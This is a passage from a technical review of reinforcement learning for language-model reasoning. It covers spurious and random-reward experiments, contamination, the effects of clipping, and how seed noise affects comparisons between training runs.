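One shortcut relies on "exclusive or" being true only when its two inputs differ. Combining B with itself therefore always gives false, and combining A with that result gives A. The model applied this shortcut correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was relevant, each with different variable names. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a related shortcut that training had never required. It had 11 opportunities to apply one with a different structure and never did.

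This result gives weaker evidence of a new strategy than the grammar experiment does. Disguising the gates hid their names, but Qwen3-4B had almost certainly seen logical expressions being simplified in pretraining. GRPO may have helped it transfer a familiar method to unfamiliar symbols.

### How many decisions does RL change?

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where a trained model differs from its base. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested both models on 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the response, but they inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed.

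| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The inserted tokens made up 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. They also accounted for most of the difference in length, raising the average response from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

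The paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions", but 4% of a 6,217-token response is about 250 tokens. Among 38 successful responses the researchers examined, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but the word alone did not produce the gain, since inserting it by a fixed rule reduced the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

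The experiment also tests a simple form of reweighting, in which RL makes the base model favour responses that were already probable. Zhang and colleagues imitated this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each response to the fourth power and rescales. It recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. At least on the harder problems, RL had trained the model to favour some of its existing options over others, using information that the base model's probabilities did not contain.

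With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's lower variety had therefore hidden some of the value of its choices, so a tie at large k does not mean RL added nothing useful. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. The researchers do not claim that RL created new reasoning paths.

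### Predicting the outcome from the base model's skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked what a model must be able to do before RL can teach it to combine skills. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same GRPO training, which rewarded only fully correct work. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, averaged over three seeds.

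| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

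Skill at the separate operations poorly predicted whether RL would improve a model. After training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. The models trained on F and 300 combined examples almost always failed at G alone, but RL still improved them. Occasional success on complete problems was a much better predictor. All nine models that had solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts improved, compared with one of the nine that had solved none.

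The exception was Gemma, which Qu later found had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of them only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, too low to show up reliably in the 9,600 attempts on test problems. The result may help reconcile Krishnamurthy et al. with Yuan et al., because two models with the same separate skills can differ in whether they ever combine them during training. Qu tested only small models on artificial problems and acknowledges that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to improve the prediction.

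### When prior and reward are joint causes

If a strategy needs both a suitable base model and a reward, there may be no single answer to how much of it is due to each. In a hypothetical example, two base models differ only in whether mid-training included multi-step shortcuts. A developer measures how often each model uses these shortcuts before and after RL with an accuracy reward.

| Mid-training data | Before RL | After RL |
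|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| With shortcuts | 2% | 60% |

RL adds 58 points to the second model and almost nothing to the first. The mid-training examples add 2 points before RL and 60 after it. RL's effect on the second model and the examples' effect after RL sum to 118 points, although the total gain is only 60. The same overcounting occurs with reward terms that work only in combination.

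Crediting the causes one at a time does not settle how much each contributed, because the result depends on the order. RL gets 58 points if it is counted after mid-training and almost none if it is counted before. Averaging the two orders gives RL about 29 points and mid-training about 31, but this split is an accounting convention, and no training run would show an effect of either size.

In this example, RL multiplies the odds of a shortcut by roughly 70 in both models. We expect this from the covariance rule, because a given reward advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting rate. The developer can therefore say what RL did to a particular base model, even though no fixed share of the final behaviour is due to RL.

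Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same pattern. Replacing half of the forward examples with backward ones lowered accuracy by 10 points before RL but raised it by 37 points after RL on the harder problems. The RL stage added 1 point for the model trained only on forward examples and 49 points for the model trained on both kinds.

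## Why can random rewards raise accuracy?

A random-reward run replaces the accuracy reward with a coin toss and keeps the rest of the training the same. It works like a placebo in a drug trial. If a change seen with the accuracy reward also appears in the random-reward run, that change does not require an informative reward.

By the covariance rule, the placebo should do nothing on average, although a habit may still become more or less common by chance, much as a neutral gene drifts in a small population. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on faulty reward checkers, give a formula that leads to the same prediction. Errors that are unrelated to anything else in the response multiply the learning signal by

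J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected).

If rewards are assigned by flipping a fair coin, correct and wrong answers are each rewarded half the time, so J is zero and the theory predicts that the model will drift rather than learn.

### What happened to Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several different rewards and tested it on MATH-500.

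| Reward | What scores 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | That most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is a true placebo. The format reward favours a particular layout. The wrong-answer reward favours responses that end in a readable answer the model often gives, so it may discourage rambling or unfinished work. For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues also used different training questions, keeping only those on which the majority answer was wrong.

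The probability of giving a random reward affected how quickly accuracy rose more than how much it rose. Probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70% all led to similar improvements. At a probability of zero, every rollout received the same reward, so the model did not change.

The effect largely disappeared outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo-2 models improved significantly only with true rewards, and random rewards generally either failed to improve Llama models or made them worse. Even within the Qwen family, the gain depended on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved within 50. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the true reward did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

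Oertell et al. (2025) dispute the effect itself. They found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and they attribute the published gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv et al. (2025) that reversed the rewards on some of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were, but it learned nothing when 50% were reversed.

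Much of the gain from random rewards may come from overcoming a poor prompt rather than from better reasoning. Shao and colleagues' figures imply that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 49% under its official prompt to about 71%. Liu, Chen and colleagues got 69.0% from the untrained model by giving it only the question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao and colleagues' paper, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims that RL improved reasoning should at least show that it beats a prompt with a few worked examples. Some of the gain may also come from answers that the grader finds more easily.

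### Code and prose

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. It appeared in 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Accuracy also rose when the researchers used prompts or a reward to encourage code, so code reasoning probably helps this model.

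Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of RL's effect on these models is to make them use code more. Other causes may also contribute. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it both stayed the same, raising code use from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would add 11.5, just over half of the random-reward gain. The rest must come from better answers within each style, or from code helping more than average on the questions where the model switched to it.

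Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, used DAPO to repeat the comparison on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and measured code use on mathematics problems and on logic puzzles.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Code use on MATH-500 | Code use on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 89.1% | 57.3% |
| True | 71.0% | 12.4% | 21.7% |
| Random | 57.5% | 94.2% | 48.2% |
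| Format | 55.3% | 96.7% | 50.7% |
| Wrong answer | 57.0% | 28.1% | 28.3% |

Both the true reward and the random reward raised accuracy on mathematics, although the true reward almost eliminated code from the model's answers and the random reward made it slightly more common. The random and wrong-answer runs finished within half a point of each other in accuracy, even though one model used code in 94% of its answers and the other in 28%. Increased use of code therefore cannot be the general reason spurious rewards help.

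Results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are further evidence against that explanation. Random rewards raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 69.2% on Operation, one of the study's logic question sets, although the model used no code before or after this training. On MATH-500, random rewards lowered its accuracy from 32.5% to 26.8%, while true rewards raised it to 38.6%.

These results also show that a developer can infer little from one model about how a reward affects style. Code use and accuracy rose together in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under spurious rewards, but in Qwen2.5-7B the largest gain in accuracy came with a switch from code to prose.

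### Does clipping favour existing habits?

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO itself favours whatever the model already does most. The suspected cause is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Let r be the token's new probability divided by its old one. In a rollout with advantage A, the token contributes

min[rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

to the objective. The clip function holds r between the two limits, and ε is often 0.2. Once a token in a rewarded rollout is 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further gains nothing. Once a token in a penalised rollout falls to 0.8 times its old probability, lowering it further gains nothing.

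These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.01 hits the upper limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can hit its lower limit of 0.72. Random rewards push such a token up and down equally often. Clipping cuts off some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so on balance the token becomes more probable. This could have made code more common in Qwen2.5-Math's answers, since most of them already used it.

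Chen and colleagues reply that the effect of clipping is far too small to explain the gain in accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, the upper clipping limit applied to about 0.1% of tokens and never to more than 0.2%. Using their training settings, they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio can understate the effect of a consistent bias because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The noise from random rewards tends to cancel over many updates, while the bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) updates if it always pointed the same way.

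Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping are better evidence. Accuracy often improved in those runs, and clipping cannot have caused those gains. Accuracy also sometimes declined in runs with clipping. Shao and colleagues also saw occasional strong runs without clipping, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain the gains. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply at about step 150.

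### Does the model remember the answers?

The MATH problems have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues used the same test and found 21.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8% for Llama. Because of this contamination, a higher score may reflect better recall.

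*Reasoning or Memorization?* also used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. According to Mao and colleagues' account, correct rewards produced sustained gains on these problems, but random and wrong-answer rewards did not.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that Qwen failed many of the problems before training because it did not reliably retrieve answers it had stored, and that training on spurious rewards strengthened the retrieval. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama.

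They then looked for the retrieval mechanism inside the network, focusing on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. In layers 18 to 20, they replaced the trained MLP weights with the weights from before training. MLPs are components that appear to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark without signs of contamination, accuracy stayed at 70%.

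The researchers had selected these MATH-500 questions because the untrained model got them wrong, yet it scored 78% on the same questions in this test. It could therefore already answer many of them, whether by reasoning or recall, and may have failed some of them earlier by bad luck. Training added 20 points in this test, and resetting the three layers removed 12 of those points.

A more selective test weakened certain neurons in layer 19 only when a classifier found signs of memorisation. It intervened on 79 of the 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems and undid 19 of the solutions. It never intervened on the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that retrieval contributes to the gain on MATH-500, but how much is unclear, because the other 109 solutions survived and Yan and colleagues believe that retrieval also extends beyond these layers.

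Random rewards can raise accuracy without contamination. Neither of the models Wu and colleagues tested could complete any Operation question from its opening, but random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on these questions from 27.2% to 53.6% and also improved Llama's. Wu and colleagues think the important condition is a good match between model and task, which they measure by pass@k. Their results mostly fit this explanation, with some exceptions. For example, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of puzzles they classify as a poor match.

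### Do strong models cope better with noise?

Chen and colleagues also connect the gains to ability. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a question are correct. Under a true reward, the scores of the correct rollouts exceed the group average by a total of n(1 − n/G). Random rewards generally give them a smaller total, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall damage. They show that

average damage = n(G − n) ÷ G, and variance of damage = n(G − n) ÷ 4G.

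With 16 rollouts, the average damage is 4 if eight are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are correct. The researchers conclude that strong models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve.

The formula supports only part of this conclusion. The average damage equals the entire push that the true reward would have given, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The damage is also as small with one correct rollout as with 15. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model has fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward by mistake. This may explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it should rise.

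Their experiments suggest that ability matters. The distilled Llama model improved under random rewards, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. When trained on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, but two stronger models improved early in training. The Llama result does not rule out contamination, because the model's base and its teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

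### Identical rollouts, different results

If improvement depended only on the quality of the rollouts, two models trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards should improve equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pretraining and one from just 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

Mao and colleagues generated a set of rollouts from each checkpoint and trained both checkpoints on both sets. The rollouts and their random scores stayed fixed, so training did not change the responses that either model learned from. For each of the four combinations, they ran 16 repeats of 500 updates and tested the models on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems.

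| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set. One of its runs reached 80% using responses from the checkpoint that solved only 2.5% of the problems. The model being trained must therefore also affect the outcome, so rollout quality can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models that learn from their own rollouts.

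The averages are much smaller than the best results. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so changes that spread the final scores widely can raise the average even if they favour no particular direction. If this explains the gains, the checkpoints differ in how easily a random change uncovers a useful way of answering.

Mao and colleagues next replaced the maths questions in training with strings of random tokens. They used random rewards and started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5%. In one condition, the prompt kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. In the other, the whole prompt was random.

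With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every test of all 32 runs. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have improved by learning or recalling answers to training problems. The instruction probably led it to produce mathematical writing and a final answer line, which some of the random updates happened to strengthen. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may have learned only to generate answers more reliably.

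### Three stages of pretraining

The researchers also repeated RL at many points in OLMo-2's development, this time with each model generating its own rollouts. They describe three stages in how OLMo-2 responds to training on arithmetic problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was "dormant", gaining on average 0.4 points from true rewards and 0.5 from random ones. By the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, it was "receptive", gaining 79.5 points from true rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. Shortly after mid-training began, it became "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards alone added 26.8 points. This gain came from four of the eight random-reward runs, which finished with accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%.

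The last stage was unstable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no comparable benefit in OLMo-2. The timing also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, true rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. SmolLM2, a smaller model, reached the receptive stage but not the autodidactic one.

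Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest average performance that any permitted training method can achieve from a given starting point within a fixed budget. Current accuracy can be a poor guide to reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same true reward.

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, because replacing the answer key with any other would leave the training process unchanged. The average gain from random rewards is therefore a lower limit on how much a model can improve without that information. The proof does not cover the best result out of many runs, since picking the best run requires the correct answers.

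### Why subtraction does not isolate the accuracy reward

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with true rewards and 21.4 with random ones. The 7.7-point difference is the effect of replacing random scores with true ones. The accuracy reward was the only reward term, so if it had been removed, every rollout would have tied and the model would not have changed. Compared with removing it, the accuracy reward's effect is the full 29.1 points.

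Subtraction also assumes that the two runs improved the model in separate ways. Both may have helped it overcome the same unsuitable prompt, for example. The true reward could have done this alone, but subtraction would leave that improvement out of the reward's estimated effect. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the random and true rewards had opposite effects on Qwen's use of code in mathematics, so the smaller gain in accuracy is not simply part of the larger one.

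If a placebo reward lowers accuracy, subtracting its effect overstates the contribution of the true reward. On MATH-500, Llama gained 6.1 points from true rewards and lost 5.7 from random ones. Subtracting the random-reward change credits true rewards with 11.8 points, almost twice what the model gained.

Random and true rewards also differ in the size and number of updates they produce. A group of answers has no effect on training if they all receive the same reward, which often happens with true rewards. If a coin toss sets the reward for each of sixteen answers, all sixteen match in only about one group in 33,000. Random rewards therefore change the model on nearly every question, including those that are far too easy or too hard. DAPO, which Wu and colleagues used, discards groups with identical rewards, so the two kinds of reward can also lead to training on different questions.

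A good control must therefore match the questions, prompt template, length limit and grader, as well as the starting model and number of steps. The questions matter because, as Mao and colleagues report, Clay et al. (2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical but did little for its MATH score when they were general conversations. Each reward also needs several runs.

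The developer could match the updates more closely by scoring the rollouts correctly and then shuffling the scores among the rollouts for the same question. If five of 16 rollouts are correct, five still score 1, but those five are chosen at random. This preserves the ties and the sizes of the advantages. As the two models diverge, they will solve different numbers of problems, so the developer may also need to copy the number of rewards per question from the true-reward run. The shuffled scores still contain some information from the answer key, because they show which questions the model sometimes solves.

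If the accuracy reward also requires the answer to be in a box or answer tags, shuffling the scores among all rollouts removes the incentive for that layout as well as for correctness. To isolate the effect of rewarding correctness, the developer would shuffle scores only among rollouts that use the layout and leave the others at zero.

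## How much of the difference between two runs is chance?

When a developer removes a reward term and trains again, the new run would differ from the old one by chance even if the term had no effect. The developer can attribute a difference to the term only if it is larger than chance alone would produce.

### Three sources of noise

Response noise arises because a model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about the order of people in a line, asking each question twice. GPT-4.1 repeated its answer 96.4% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 64.8%. Averaging over many responses to each question reduces this noise.

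Averaging does not help with every measure. GPT-4.1 gave different answers to two equivalent wordings of a question 12.1% of the time. It also gave different answers 3.6% of the time when the wording had not changed, so sensitivity to wording may not explain all of the 12.1%.

Question noise arises because a test includes only a sample of the possible questions. One checkpoint of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and 55.6% on 500 questions.

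Seed noise arises during training because the seed fixes the order of the data, the starting values of any new parameters and, in RL, the rollouts the model learns from. Measuring this noise requires more training runs.

For a single run, the three sources combine as

variance of the score = S² + B/m + W/(mk),

where m is the number of questions and k the number of responses to each. S is the standard deviation between seeds, B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W is the average variance of a single response to a given question. More responses shrink only the last part, and more questions shrink the last two. Neither affects S.

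In an invented example, accuracy averages 50%, S is 5 percentage points, B is 0.15 and W is 0.10.

| Design | Error from questions and responses, in points | Total error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 500 questions, 1 response each | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 run, 500 questions, 64 responses each | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 1 run, 5,000 questions, 64 responses each | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 runs, 500 questions, 1 response each | 1.9 | 3.1 |

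The third design uses 320,000 responses and estimates the score of its one checkpoint with very little error, but it gives no information about what a second run would score. The fourth uses only 2,000 responses and is much more informative about the recipe. If we test two recipes on the same questions, much of the question noise cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

Some discrepancies have causes other than chance, and running more seeds would not correct them. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint of Verma's agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he has not found out why. Another of his trained models beat its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable token, but lost by 23.6 points when both used their thinking mode.

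### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer trains n runs with a reward term and n without it, and the seed-to-seed standard deviation is σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true effect of size Δ reliably, the developer needs Δ to be at least (z_α/2 + z_β) standard errors, which gives

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ² ÷ Δ².

The two z values are points on the standard normal distribution. The usual choice of z_α/2 is 1.96, which limits false positives to 5% when the term has no effect. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ, which is called the test's power.

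Verma put his own seed-to-seed deviation, about 5 points, into this formula.

| True effect | Runs for each recipe | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many runs. The figures are slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs, because the developer must also estimate σ from the same data.

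With σ at 5 points, three runs for each recipe would detect a true 5-point effect only about 23% of the time. A difference would have to exceed 8 points to count as significant, so any significant estimate would overstate the effect by at least 60%.

The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run instead, since those checkpoints share a history. The margin of error from the test questions can't replace σ either.

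A developer can also try to reduce σ. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model stored at 4-bit precision varied about a third as much between seeds as the 16-bit version, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. But a setup that varies less may also respond less to the reward, so the developer should check that the effect has not shrunk too.

### A bonus with no demonstrable effect

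In October 2026, Jiang and Zhai reported an unusually careful test of a reward term added to raise invariance, the share of question pairs on which the model gives the same answer to both wordings. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on ordering questions, each in four equivalent versions, and sampled four answers to each version. A correct answer earned 1 point. Answers that agreed with those to the other versions more often than chance would predict earned a bonus of up to a quarter of a point.

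The bonus could not have had any effect in the original runs. GRPO compared the four answers to a single version, and every answer was either yes or no, so all the correct answers in a group earned the same total reward, as did all the wrong ones. When a group has only two different totals, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. Jiang and Zhai checked the training logs and found that the advantages pointed in exactly the same direction as they would have without the bonus.

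They then changed the algorithm so that the bonus could have an effect. All 16 answers to a question formed one group, and an answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, with no division. They ran this version with and without the bonus, using two seeds for each, and measured invariance on twelve relations absent from the training data.

| Seed | Without bonus | With bonus | Difference in points | 95% interval |
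|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 82.8% | 84.6% | +1.8 | +1.4 to +2.3 |
| 43 | 81.5% | 81.7% | +0.2 | −0.2 to +0.6 |

Jiang and Zhai calculated their intervals by resampling the test questions for models they had already trained, so the intervals leave out seed noise. Someone who saw only seed 42 would therefore be too confident that the bonus worked, because its interval is narrow and well above zero. Changing the seed moved invariance by 1.3 points without the bonus, 2.8 points with it, and 2.2 points under the original recipe. Those gaps imply a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 1.5 points. An interval that included seed noise would be nearly ten times as wide as the one for seed 42.

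The training records also suggest that any effect of the bonus should be small. In each run with the bonus, only 32 to 34 of the 600 steps changed the model, because on the other steps every answer had the same reward. On 30 of those steps, the bonus changed the direction of the advantages, by an average of about 3 degrees. The most common answer to a question was nearly always the correct one, so rewarding agreement had almost the same effect as rewarding correctness.

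This is the right way to report a term with no demonstrable effect, but it does not prove that the effect is zero. The two differences average 1 point, and a 95% interval based on those two values runs from about −9 to +11. If the standard deviation really is about 1.5 points, detecting a true effect of 1 point would take about 38 runs of each version.

The effect of training as a whole is much clearer. The original recipe raised invariance from 60.0% to 83.5% with one seed and 81.3% with the other. The roughly 2-point difference between seeds is too small to explain a gain of more than 20 points. The bonus was inactive, so it cannot have contributed to the gain.

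### Accuracy can vary while other traits stay the same

A developer who has measured the seed noise in accuracy still does not know the noise in other traits. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model with 36 billion parameters on Greek reasoning traces. They ran the training three times, changing only the seed. In testing, they always took the model's most probable next token, so the results contained no response noise.

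| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Required answer line missing | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured from single runs, so five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. A test of that size has an error of about 3.4 points either way, so an ordinary error bar would have missed much of the variation.

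The typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe both language and length as stable. The Greek share had little room to vary because it was at its maximum. Length varied by 14% of its average, proportionally more than accuracy, but it counts as stable because this variation was small compared with the drop from about 1,010 words before fine-tuning to about 150 afterwards. The effect on language was just as clear, since none of 1,000 traces from the original model was in Greek.

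Style and format can vary between runs at least as much as accuracy does. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so a single run would be very weak evidence of how a change in the recipe affects that share.

These runs used supervised fine-tuning, and RL may have more or less seed noise. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. According to the seed-count formula, detecting a 5-point effect could therefore take from 4 to about 480 runs per recipe.

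The formula also assumes that scores form a bell curve, but here two runs scored about 76% and one collapsed. Random-reward runs on OLMo-2 split similarly, with half improving greatly at one checkpoint. Suppose one run in three collapses whatever the recipe. If a developer trains each of two equally good recipes three times, there is a 42% chance that one recipe has at least one collapse and the other has none. The developer could easily mistake this for a difference in stability between the recipes.

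Which training stage a developer repeats also matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied RL to a fine-tuned model, which reduced the rate of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%. A control with random rewards left the rate about the same. Both runs started from the same model, so the spread of 3% to 41%, which came from repeating the fine-tuning, does not undermine this result. The researchers would need to repeat both stages to claim that fine-tuning followed by RL reliably gives a rate of 2.5%.

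### Small noise in accuracy, larger noise in errors

RL runs can be much more consistent. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems with stricter and looser versions of an accuracy reward. Of the versions they ran with three seeds, the loosest required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, and the strictest required it to pass every test, including large ones that a slow program would fail. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model after 6,000 steps, with the standard deviation between seeds.

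| Measure | Short tests only | All tests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in one attempt | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | −8.6 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 | +11.5 |

The top row evidently covers more than the hard problems, since the three rates would otherwise add up to over 100%.

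The stricter reward changed how the programs failed much more than the choice of seed did, although it had no apparent effect on accuracy. Fewer programs were too slow, and more gave wrong answers or crashed. Three runs were enough to establish this because the effects were large.

The noise differed between measures within the same runs. Under the stricter reward, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for accuracy and 3.3 points for wrong answers and crashes. Averaging over more problems probably reduces the noise in accuracy. Random variation between responses is too small to explain the 3.3 points, because the evaluation used ten responses to each of 123 hard problems, which limits its contribution to about 1.4 points.

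By the formula, detecting a 2-point effect takes one run per reward if σ is 0.5 points and 43 if σ is 3.3 points. A developer who measured the noise in accuracy and assumed it applied to every trait would therefore be far too confident about the errors. These numbers are rough because each estimate of σ comes from only three runs.

Zheng and colleagues' results also narrow the scope of Verma's conclusion that most small gains reported from RL could not be distinguished from chance by his calculation. He assumes a deviation of 5 points, which he measured on one or a few GPUs, whereas the 32-billion-parameter runs used 256. Whether chance could explain a published gain of 2 points can therefore depend on the setup. The 7-billion-parameter models varied by about 0.7 to 1.0 points, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to their starting conditions. But size does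 not reliably predict variation, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos' model had 36 billion parameters in total, about 4 billion of them active for each token, and varied by 4.4 points.

If a study didn't repeat its runs, readers can still compare an effect with the noise found in similar work. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 74-point effect of M-Thinker's language check on consistency, but it could explain the 4-point effect of the alignment term on accuracy.

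### Searching many features for a difference

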